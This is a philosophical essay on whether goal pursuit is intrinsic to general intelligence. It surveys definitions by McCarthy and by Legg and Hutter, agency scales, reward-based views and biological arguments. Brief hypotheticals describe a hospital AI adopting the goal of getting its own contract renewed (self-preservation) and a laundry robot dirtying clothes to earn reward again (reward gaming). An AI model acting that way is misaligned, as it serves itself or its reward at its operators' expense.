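# Is Goal Pursuit Part of General Intelligence, or a Separate Property?

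## What is being asked, and the words it needs

General intelligence, in people or machines, is competence across a very wide range of tasks and subjects (its breadth, or generality), including ones the system was not prepared for. Goal pursuit is choosing outputs because of the outcomes they will probably bring about. Researchers disagree about how the two relate. Some define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Others hold that a system could know and reason about almost everything without pursuing any goals.

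The disagreement matters in practice because developers now build both models that answer questions on nearly any subject and systems that work on an assignment for hours without help. If breadth and goal pursuit are separable, developers can build a broad system that doesn't pursue goals. Otherwise, any broad enough system will also pursue goals, with whatever dangers that brings.

### A hospital with long queues

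Suppose a hospital wants shorter waiting times in its emergency department. It could buy a system that forecasts each morning how many patients will be waiting at each hour and leaves managers to decide how to respond. It could buy one that recommends a schedule, which a manager accepts or rejects. Or it could buy one that changes the schedule itself, measures the effect on the queue, and keeps adjusting.

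Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, grades systems by how much the user has to intervene, and the hospital's options fit his scale. The forecaster is an information system, which is the lowest level, and the recommender is one level up. The next three levels are an assistant that acts only after the user confirms each action, a system that acts while the user watches and can step in, and a system that needs the user only to specify the task.

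His scale measures autonomy, meaning how far a system works without human direction or approval at each step. It does not show when the system starts pursuing a goal. The hospital software starts optimizing for short waits as soon as it recommends schedules, because it has to compare them by the waits they would produce. That comparison stays the same if the hospital later lets the software enter the best schedule itself. So goal pursuit begins with the move from forecasting to recommending, and the later move to control adds mostly autonomy and persistence.

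The second move is still a large one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), healthcare systems so far fall at various points between these two, and some remain supportive tools much like older decision-support software.

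### How strongly a system can pursue a goal

The weakest form of goal pursuit is carrying out a goal given for one task. A manager asks for the best roster for Tuesday, the system returns it, and the goal ends. A stronger form is keeping a goal over time without supervision, as when the controller keeps the average wait under two hours all winter. The strongest is pursuing self-set goals, which the system adopts itself rather than receiving from a user or designer. A hospital system with such goals might start working to reduce readmissions, or to get its own contract renewed, without being asked.

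Molina distinguishes achievement goals, such as a car's destination, which end once they are reached, from maintenance goals, such as a thermostat's temperature range, which stay in force. He also separates external goals, which come from the user's requests, from internal goals, which the system generates. Most of his internal goals are less independent than the name suggests, because they are subgoals or derive from criteria the developers wrote in. His example is a warehouse robot that heads for the charging station when its battery runs low. In one sense the robot set itself that goal, but charging is useful only because it lets the robot make deliveries.

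In the strong sense, self-set goals are ends rather than means. Chai and Railton (2025) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that current systems mostly lack such goals, because the people operating a system usually supply its end goal and leave it to choose subgoals and plans. They add that the general idea of agency doesn't require end goals to come from outside the agent, since people and animals revise their end goals too.

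It seems better to treat autonomy and setting one's own goals as separate properties, because a system could have either without the other. A controller could run unattended for years on a goal that the hospital board wrote, while another system might think up its own projects but need approval for each. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this separation. It defines an agent as autonomous when no one retains authority over its behavior, wherever its goals came from, even if a builder installed them and then gave up control. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes close to treating self-set goals as the highest level of autonomy, since the "self-directedness" that its experiments vary covers both freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals.

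Persistence and initiative can also be measured separately. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores each on its own scale from 0 to 4. The persistence scale, "temporal commitment", runs from abandoning a task at once to holding a plan against deliberate disruption. The initiative scale, "volition", runs from complete dependence on prompts to sustained, self-directed activity across contexts. A system could score 4 on commitment and 0 on volition.

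### Four familiar cases

A thermostat keeps one variable within a range, indefinitely and without supervision, so it has a good deal of persistence but almost no breadth. At best it behaves as if it had a goal. Whether that counts as pursuing a goal in the full sense is debatable, because the thermostat only compares a reading with a threshold, and any prediction was made by the person who designed it.

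A chess engine predicts by searching through possible moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best positions. This is a very pure kind of goal pursuit, but the goal ends with the game and the skill doesn't carry over to anything else. Molina's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess.

A question-answering model has the opposite profile. It can explain a tax rule, translate a poem and list the causes of a fever, but in its simplest form it stops after each answer. A person has both great breadth and goals of all three strengths, many of them self-set.

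So in familiar cases breadth and goal pursuit vary independently, at least up to a point. The thermostat and the chess engine show only that goal pursuit can exist without breadth, which nobody disputes. The claim that breadth can exist without goal pursuit rests on the question-answering model, and a skeptic has two replies. One is that the model's breadth falls short of general intelligence, and that goals would supply exactly what is missing. The other is that its breadth comes from the writings of people who had goals. Both replies are worth taking seriously, and examples like the thermostat can't answer them.

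### Four claims that sound alike

"General intelligence involves goals" can mean several things, and people often run them together:

- Goal pursuit is part of what general intelligence means.
- A system needs goal pursuit in order to acquire general intelligence.
- Goal pursuit tends to follow from general intelligence, or from the uses people make of it.
- The two are independent, so that a system can have a great deal of either and little of the other.

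The claim about meaning is a proposal about how to use words. No experiment could refute it, and it doesn't limit what engineers can build. Someone who accepts it won't call a very broad question-answering system intelligent if the system pursues no goals, but that doesn't affect how well the system answers questions.

The claim about acquisition concerns a system's history, and evidence can count for or against it. Chai and Railton defend a version of this claim, arguing that anyone who acts on an expectation runs an experiment, since the outcome may not match. A mismatch corrects the learner's picture of the world, and a learner with more freedom to act gets more corrections. On their account, intelligence and agency had to evolve together in nature, beginning with organisms that solved the problems of surviving and reproducing. Their artificial example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program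 that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input.

AlphaZero is weaker support than it looks, because board games offer unlimited practice and perfect scoring, unlike hospitals. Evolution shows one route to intelligence, but there may be others. A system that needed goals while it learned by acting could still have none later, when it only makes forecasts.

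The claim that goals follow from intelligence could refer to two mechanisms. Breadth or skill might produce goals inside the system, or people might supply the goals because a goal-pursuing system is more useful to them. In the hospital, managers find the recommended schedules so reliable that they approve them unread, and one day somebody removes the approval step without changing the model. A person can expect this to happen everywhere and still believe that intelligence and goal pursuit are independent. The tool AI proposal, in which the system only computes and displays answers and people act on them, can therefore be sound in principle but hard to maintain in practice.

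### Predictors, planners and agents

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or continuations and that nobody has selected for the effects of those outputs. The queue forecaster is a predictor if its developers judged it only by how closely its forecasts matched the real queues. If they had instead tried many versions and kept the one whose forecasts led managers to produce the shortest waits, it would not be a predictor in this sense, even though its screen would look the same.

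To forecast well, a system needs some world model, an internal representation from which it can predict what follows from a situation or an action. This predictive sense matters more here, but Molina notes that the literature also uses the term for a running record of the current state of things, such as which beds are full and who is on shift.

A planner uses such predictions to compare possible actions and rank them. Suppose the world model predicts an average wait of 140 minutes under the present roster, 125 if the clinic opens an hour earlier, and 110 if two nurses move to the evening shift. The planner picks the action *a* with the lowest expected wait, E[wait | *a*], so it moves the nurses. The preference for shorter waits comes from a separate criterion, not from the predictions. If the hospital replaced waiting time with overtime cost, the planner might use the same world model and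 choose not to move the nurses. Much of the argument over whether prediction and planning can be separated is about whether the world model and the criterion remain distinct in systems that learn everything at once.

An agent is a system that plans, or acts as if it does, and carries out the chosen actions itself. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. For example, "When more than thirty people are waiting, open the second triage desk" is a policy that involves no planning.

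Policies often come from reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens behavior that led to higher reward. The controller tries different adjustments in a simulated hospital, receives a score after each one that is higher when waits are shorter, and becomes more likely to repeat the adjustments that preceded high scores. After enough rounds, it may add staff before the evening rush, although no programmer wrote code for it to compare possible futures. The definition of an agent includes the words "as if" because an outside observer can find it hard to tell a learned habit from an explicit plan.

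Pretraining, by contrast, trains a model to predict a large fixed body of data, usually text. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, begin this way. Chai and Railton stress that the process is generic, using a general learning algorithm and a great deal of data, with no hand-written rules. The resulting models can handle "what if?" questions, although Chai and Railton judge this ability still relatively shallow. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning afterwards, so a finished chatbot is usually not a pure predictor.

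Most current agents also have a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds inputs to a model, runs its outputs and repeats. In the hospital, a scaffold could send a language model the latest queue figures every ten minutes with a prompt asking what to change, then pass the reply to the scheduling software. The model alone answers once and stops, while the combination keeps a goal for as long as the loop runs. So "does this model pursue goals?" may have one answer for the model and another for the combination. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behavior from questions put to the bare model relies on a strong, unsubstantiated assumption, because the scaffold changes the model's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

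### Agency by degrees

People use "agent" in different ways, not always as defined above. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) cites a 1995 warning by Wooldridge and Jennings that the word might become a "noise term", and thinks it more or less has. Bent's evidence includes two papers from the same conference. One uses "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and the other uses it for systems that learn to play hide-and-seek through reinforcement learning.

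She proposes that an agent must, at a minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives through several steps, and keep an awareness of the environment's state between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet this minimum. A year later, Lassiter and Bent still found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and tools.

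Above her minimum Bent grades systems by degree, and this is now the usual approach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, and they adapt its levels from those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so that the same limited powers score 1 in a simulation, 2 when they work only through people and 3 in the physical world. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Generality runs from a single task to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Their examples are AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program), two language models that newer ones have since replaced, and Waymo's driverless car:

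| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality, where it scores lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything but generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute part of that rise to stronger reasoning and part to tools, and they observe that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold and surroundings. These scores are expert judgments about four systems rather than measurements, but they fit the view that generality can change separately from the other properties.

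*Active Inference* (2026) objects to ladders of this sort in general. It argues that levels make autonomy look like one spectrum when it has several dimensions, and that autonomy and goal-directedness together do not fully capture agency, which also involves beliefs, intentions and a grasp of obligations.

The table is hard to use as a measure of goal pursuit because goal complexity measures how intricate a goal a system can handle, not how firmly it holds on to one. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot of the kind Bent would not count as an agent, therefore scores higher on it than AlphaGo, which only tries to win. Self-set goals appear only at level 5 of the same scale, as though a system had to master every complicated goal before it could adopt a simple one of its own. In discussing generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that more general agents can establish and pursue self-set objectives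 across domains. This may be true, but it is one of the points in dispute, and a scale that assumes this claim cannot be used as evidence for it.

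## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

Many AI researchers include goals in the definition of intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an introduction for lay readers. The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money, so a chess player who sees the winning move but is too weak to lift the piece is no less intelligent by this definition. McCarthy didn't think the definition was complete. He wrote that there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that didn't relate it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should count as intelligent.

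Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what definitions by psychologists and AI researchers have in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their best argument for including goals is their reply to definitions that omit them. One from 1921 equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, which might make a library intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that knowledge has to be usable for some purpose. Another definition, signed by 52 experts, lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, which Legg and Hutter treat as means to achieving goals. Anyone who lacked one of these abilities would achieve less across varied environments, so a definition in terms of goals already covers them, along with useful abilities that people don't have.

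They concede that a system with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they argue that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. On this argument, goals are necessary for observing intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying they are necessary for having it.

### Scoring a policy in every environment

Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a formula for the universal intelligence Υ of a policy π:

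Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The formula doesn't restrict how the policy works internally. An environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because an examiner can't explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines.

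V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which also means they don't have to decide how much to discount later rewards. Within that limit, the sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily gives higher scores to agents that, on average, make the simpler guess.

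The sum in the formula accounts for breadth, and V measures success at goals. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well only at chess, which carries little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in which situations scores higher. AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a practical test of it.

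### Guessing coins and climbing a slide

Two of Legg and Hutter's examples, slightly adapted, show what the formula rewards. In each round of the first, a player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show, and the guess has no effect on the coins. A right guess in round k earns 2^(−k), so a player who was always right would earn 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which adds up to 1. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round, which earns 0.5 on average.

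In the second example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, which earns 2^(−k). Always resting earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …, which totals 0.0625. Climbing at every opportunity earns 0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + …, which totals about 0.333.

Suppose the shortest program for the coin game is 2 bits long and the shortest program for the slide is 3 bits long. Real programs would be much longer, but these lengths give simple weights of 1/4 and 1/8.

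| Policy | Coin game | Slide | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "one", always rests | 0.500 | 0.0625 | 0.133 |
| Guesses "one", always climbs | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Chooses at random | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

The first two policies do equally well with the coins. On the slide, the first takes whichever action gives the larger immediate reward, while the second gives up a small reward for a larger one in the next round. The short-sighted policy does worse there than random choice, because a random agent sometimes climbs.

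Prediction is the special case in which actions are guesses that don't affect what happens next. In any such environment, a pure predictor can get the highest possible score if it has learned the odds. The slide accepts only "rest" or "climb", so even a predictor that forecasts the reward of each choice perfectly needs an added rule to turn its forecasts into actions. If the rule is to take the action with the highest forecast total reward, the combination is a planner and scores 0.333. If the rule is to repeat the most common past action, the same predictor may rest forever and score 0.0625.

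The weights determine how much planning counts. In the table, climbing raises the total by a quarter. If the slide had the shorter program, the weights would swap and climbing would nearly double the total, from 0.078 to 0.146. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that produces these weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a related problem. Agents' relative scores can change depending on which machine runs the programs, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems.

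### Reward, experience and language models

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve a single end, "the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Calderonio, *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a squirrel hiding nuts needs perception, memory, motor control, knowledge and some social intelligence to meet the single objective of keeping its hunger low. Silver and his colleagues also conjectured that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence. This conjecture is about how systems acquire intelligence, and they offered no guarantee about how much experience that would take.

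Critics have objected both to measuring reward with a single number and to maximizing it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports an objection by Vamplew and colleagues that one scalar reward can't capture intelligence, because desires such as hunger and the need for sleep coexist and can't replace each other. This seems right about people, but it supports having several goals rather than none.

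Chen adds that a reward-based definition overrates greedy agents, which take the most they can at every stage, whereas people usually admire a child who waits for a second marshmallow. This objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, as the slide example shows, because total reward favors the patient agent. Chen also argues that if the examiner scores only the final result, a lucky agent can look like one with foresight. Legg and Hutter give an example of this problem. Someone offers a player a series of ten-dollar notes, and saying "yes" wins the note each time until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A dim player who says "no" survives, although "yes" was the intelligent answer given the evidence. Legg and Hutter propose averaging over many environments, so that luck mostly cancels out.

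Chen also describes a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so it can wash them again. Chen thinks that pursuing reward so single-mindedly doesn't fit the ordinary idea of intelligence. A defender of the definition could say that the robot is intelligent and that its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect that human-produced data will not be enough to sustain progress. They want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human judgments of their answers. For a user who wants help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

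Later in 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton used McCarthy's definition against language models, arguing that they have no goals because they learn to imitate what a person would say. Patel suggested that predicting the next piece of text was their goal. Sutton disagreed, saying that predicting the text does not influence it. He added that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do, so the model has nothing to learn from when it acts.

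Sutton's notion of a goal is narrower than Legg and Hutter's. The player's guesses don't affect the coins either, but the coin game still counts toward universal intelligence. His criticism also applies better to pretraining than to finished models, since developers now commonly use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where the model's own output either solves the problem or fails. This training gives the model something to achieve in each task, although the developers choose it.

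### Who supplies the goal

All these definitions need a goal against which to score a system, but the examiner can supply it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the goal by determining which events bring reward. An agent with its own preferences would lose points whenever they conflicted with the reward. If it preferred to stay at the bottom of the slide, for example, its score would drop from 0.333 to 0.0625.

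Letting the system choose its own goals would spoil the measure. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez imagines an environment that switches at random between 0 and 1. An agent there could adopt every possible pattern for the next thousand steps as a goal. One of those patterns is bound to occur, so the agent would achieve a goal without acting or using any intelligence. Gamez presents this as an objection to goal-based measures in general. It applies to any measure that accepts whatever goals a system picks, but not to Legg and Hutter's, in which the environment fixes the reward in advance.

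McCarthy's wording is even more compatible with intelligence that doesn't pursue goals, because a system can have an ability without using it. For example, a question-answering model that can produce a good plan for any goal a user names has much of the ability in McCarthy's definition, whether or not it pursues any goals between questions.

The definitions require more than forecasting. To score high on Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent has to choose actions for their outcomes when the environment rewards it for doing so, and keep doing this over many steps in long environments. The measure therefore requires an agent to pursue a given goal with some persistence, but not to set its own goals.

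OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like some academic definitions, this one requires autonomy, but the people who pay for the work decide what is valuable. A system could meet the definition by working without supervision on projects that other people chose, as a contractor might.

In Calderonio's thought experiment, a car factory runs without people once someone has pressed the start button. One day the robots find a part missing and redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that they haven't decided anything, because they are running a program that someone else started for a purpose that someone else chose. He concludes that AI systems may not be agents at all. This conclusion depends on a demanding idea of agency, since the robots do choose and carry out steps toward a working car. But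 the example shows that a system can solve problems very flexibly even when its purpose comes entirely from outside.

Some definitions require more than the ability to achieve goals. Calderonio quotes Roli and colleagues (2022), who hold that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. This requirement does not follow from McCarthy's definition or Legg and Hutter's, so it needs separate support.

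### Prediction instead of goals

Gamez wants to remove goals from the measure. Suppose two agents form the same good plan for moving a heavy rock, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on rewards would rate the strong agent as more intelligent, which Gamez considers a mistake. This is a fair objection to tests of whole robots, but it applies less to Legg and Hutter's formula, in which the agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so muscles can count as part of the environment. McCarthy's phrase "computational part" excludes strength outright. Gamez also points out that achieving many human goals, such as drinking beer and watching Netflix, is weak evidence of a person's intelligence.

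His alternative rests on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. In *P*, Gamez (2025) adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the same shortest-program measure that gives K, to account for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment the agent perceives. The algorithm produced a measurement for both an agent in a virtual maze and one that predicted time series. These experiments show that the calculation is feasible on small cases, but they can't settle whether what it measures should be called intelligence.

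Chen considers predictive definitions highly testable but thinks they miss the link between knowing and doing. If two people forecast rain equally well but only one takes an umbrella, a purely predictive measure gives them the same score. It would also count weather and earthquake forecasting systems as intelligent. Chen regards this as a flaw, though a defender of the measure might accept it. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

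The word "benefit" implies a goal, because an outcome is a benefit only by some standard. The person without the umbrella may not mind getting wet, in which case the two people differ in what they want, not in how intelligent they are. If both want to stay dry, the one who leaves the umbrella at home has failed at something that looks like intelligence, and Chen's definition captures that failure while Gamez's doesn't. Goertzel (2012) is wary of both approaches in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*. He accepts that prediction and reward are closely related to intelligence in humans and animals, but questions mathematical theories that extend the relation far beyond them.

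Chen also writes that intelligent subjects can't make predictions unless they are motivated to gain benefits. This is much closer to requiring that the system have its own goals, and the umbrella example doesn't support it. A weather model forecasts rain without any interest in staying dry, and a person who wants to stay dry can use the forecast.

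## The argument from living organisms that general intelligence needs goals of its own

Sutton complained that language models have no goals. Some biologists and philosophers make a stronger claim, that a system can be generally intelligent only if it sets its own goals rather than getting them from a user or designer. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make this case in detail in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Jaeger (2023) extends it in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* and proposes "algorithmic mimicry" as a more honest name for the field.

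Both papers use Herbert Roitblat's list of the marks of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, dealing with ambiguity, creating new representations of what one knows, and setting and adjusting one's own goals. A system that doesn't set its own goals therefore lacks general intelligence by definition, but this does little to settle whether intelligence needs such goals. The more interesting claim is that such a system will also fail at common sense, dealing with ambiguity and creating new representations.

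### From staying alive to cracking coconuts

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, or it dies.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, which gives it goals that nobody else supplied.
3. These goals let it pick out what is relevant in its surroundings and find new uses for things.
4. Nobody can list those uses in advance.
5. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its designers fixed beforehand, explicitly or implicitly.
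6. So no algorithm can match an organism at finding new uses, which general intelligence requires.

A living cell makes the proteins and fats that form its membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions in which the cell can make more of them. A bacterium swims toward sugar because it needs sugar. Roli and colleagues don't think having such a goal takes consciousness or even a nervous system, only an internal organization that helps determine what the organism does. A program doesn't have to maintain itself, and Jaeger points out that someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance.

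The argument uses the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles that an organism meets. A step affords climbing to an animal with suitable legs and a reason to go up. What a thing affords therefore depends on the agent's abilities and goals as well as on the thing.

Their main example is a car's engine block. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack (the cylinders hold bottles) or a hard edge for cracking coconuts. They argue that nobody could list all its uses, and that nobody can deduce one use from another because each depends on different physical properties. People exploit such properties when they improvise, for instance by plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

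A planning program, by contrast, starts with a description of the objects, their properties and the available actions. Roli and colleagues compare this to building with LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways but only as their shapes allow. A person with tape and a knife can build things that no list of bricks and rules covers. They conclude that true general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, even if it controls a robot. They still allow that AI systems could have "quite impressive and general abilities".

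### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty for programs that reason using logic. If a hospital moves two nurses to the evening shift, a program can work out the new roster, but it also needs to know that the move doesn't change the number of beds, the price of bandages or anyone's blood type. There are far too many unchanged facts to write a separate rule for each. Philosophers later broadened this "frame problem" into the question of how anyone can tell what is relevant without first checking everything.

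Jaeger presents the frame problem as a regress. An algorithm needs a defined set of options to search. Choosing that set requires knowing which features of the situation are relevant, and finding those features is another problem that needs its own set of options, and so on. He also borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a small world, where every problem is well defined, and a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Jaeger thinks that algorithms are confined to small worlds and so never face the frame problem, and that organisms live in a large world, where their needs determine what they look for.

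Jaeger's example is a bacterium that can tell nutrients from toxins. The bacterium got this ability from evolution. It didn't choose the distinction and can't revise it. If natural selection can give an organism a sense of what is relevant, perhaps training can give a network one too. Jaeger would reply that the bacterium acts for itself, while a trained network serves its designers. But that difference is about whose goal the sorting serves, and it doesn't show that the network sorts any worse.

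People also judge relevance for goals that aren't their own. A lawyer picks out the facts that help a client, and a triage nurse ranks patients on a scale that a committee wrote. A defender of the argument could say that people can do this only because they grew up as creatures with needs. The thesis would then be a claim about how systems acquire intelligence, and it would need evidence that they can't acquire it any other way.

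*What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science has yet solved the problem of relevance. So we still lack an explanation of how organisms tell what is relevant, and until we have one, it is hard to be confident that they need goals of their own to do it.

### Understanding that comes from acting

The active inference framework provides another version of the biological argument. *Active inference goes to school* explains that anything that persists has to stay within a limited range of states, such as a body temperature of about 37°C in people. The brain has a generative model that predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the organism can correct the model or act to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold may put on a coat.

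Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, see similarities between such models and generative AI, but they call the AI models passive. An organism's model has to capture and control what the organism will sense as a result of its actions, and every action tests the model. They argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding.

The argument from living organisms combines two things, acting on the world and doing so to stay alive, but only the first tests an organism's model of the world. A laboratory robot that mixes chemicals on a company's schedule can get the same corrections to its model as a chemist who mixes them out of curiosity. So even if experiments on active and passive learning showed that understanding requires action, understanding might not require self-set goals.

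In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit argues that language models already fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and he gives reasons why they may gain one. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again arguably has a simple version of this loop.

*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own, which is to minimize expected free energy. Expected free energy is roughly the surprise and uncertainty the agent expects from a course of action. One objection is that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence need not be intelligent, and that real autonomy might require a material body.

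### What language models lack as agents

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies a biological definition of agency to ChatGPT. Under this definition, an agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its own existence must give it standards of success and failure (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with its environment (interactional asymmetry). For example, when a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement may serve the patient's goals, but it isn't the patient's action.

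They conclude that language models lack individuality, because people keep them running and a finished model's output doesn't change the model. Models lack normativity because the measure of error in training comes from outside them and nothing is at stake for them when they answer badly. Whether they have interactional asymmetry is less clear. A model responds only when prompted, but its own words become part of its next input, and a scaffold with planning and tools gives it more control over what happens next.

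One of their observations about normativity fits poorly with the rest of their paper. They write that ChatGPT never realizes its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models. By their definition, a model that checks its own work still isn't an agent, because it didn't originate the standard it applies. This means that a system can notice errors without having norms of its own.

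Barandiaran and Almendros don't conclude from this that language models are incapable. They think dismissive labels such as "stochastic parrots" (systems that string words together by probability without understanding them) obscure what the models can do, and they prefer "library-that-talks". Jaeger starts from much the same biology but puts himself firmly on the "stochastic parrots" side, so people can accept this biology and still disagree about how capable these systems are.

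### Learning what matters from other people's records

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "purpose-structured" because they learn from text that expresses people's purposes. This suggests how a system without needs could still judge relevance. For example, a doctor's notes might mention a fever and a recent trip abroad but not the color of the patient's socks. To predict thousands of such notes well, a model has to learn which details doctors attend to, but it doesn't have to care whether the patient recovers.

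Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to organisms because organisms depend precariously on their environment. In his view, a tool has only the derived intelligence of whoever designs or uses it, so he would credit the system's intelligence to those people. That may be a fair way to assign credit, but medical students also learn from other people's records which symptoms matter, and a correct diagnosis helps the patient wherever the knowledge came from.

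But records cover only what mattered to their writers in the situations they met, and people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. A new disease, or a job that depends on touch, could expose gaps that an organism would fill by trying things out. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds* argues that language models do use the affordances of language, though it accepts that people, who have more senses, use them differently.

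### Whether anyone has to list the possibilities

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that these properties will help and that pushing the block to the left won't, and it gets no sign of progress until the coconut cracks. They conclude that the robot will succeed only by luck, or if its program already contains the knowledge it needs.

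They also describe that knowledge: engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about opening a coconut with an engine block, but a system that has learned many such generalities from text could combine them into uses that nobody wrote down. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a child with a small vocabulary produces new ones. Similarly, designers who can't list every use of an object might still build a system that finds them.

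Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that nobody spells out a neural network's categories, but they say that the algorithm and its training, including the designers' measure of success, fix those categories implicitly. But if everything a network could ever come to represent counts as implicitly fixed, a brain's genes, cells and experience might fix its possibilities in the same way. They deny this because they think organisms aren't algorithms. Their main reason is that nobody can state an organism's possibilities in advance. That isn't enough to show that organisms aren't algorithms, because, as they note themselves, some programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

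They also appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that no formal model captures everything an organism can do. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness proof, and add that relevant statements about numbers that the theory can't prove or disprove are extremely rare in practice. If the comparison holds, behavior that algorithms can't reproduce might be just as rare.

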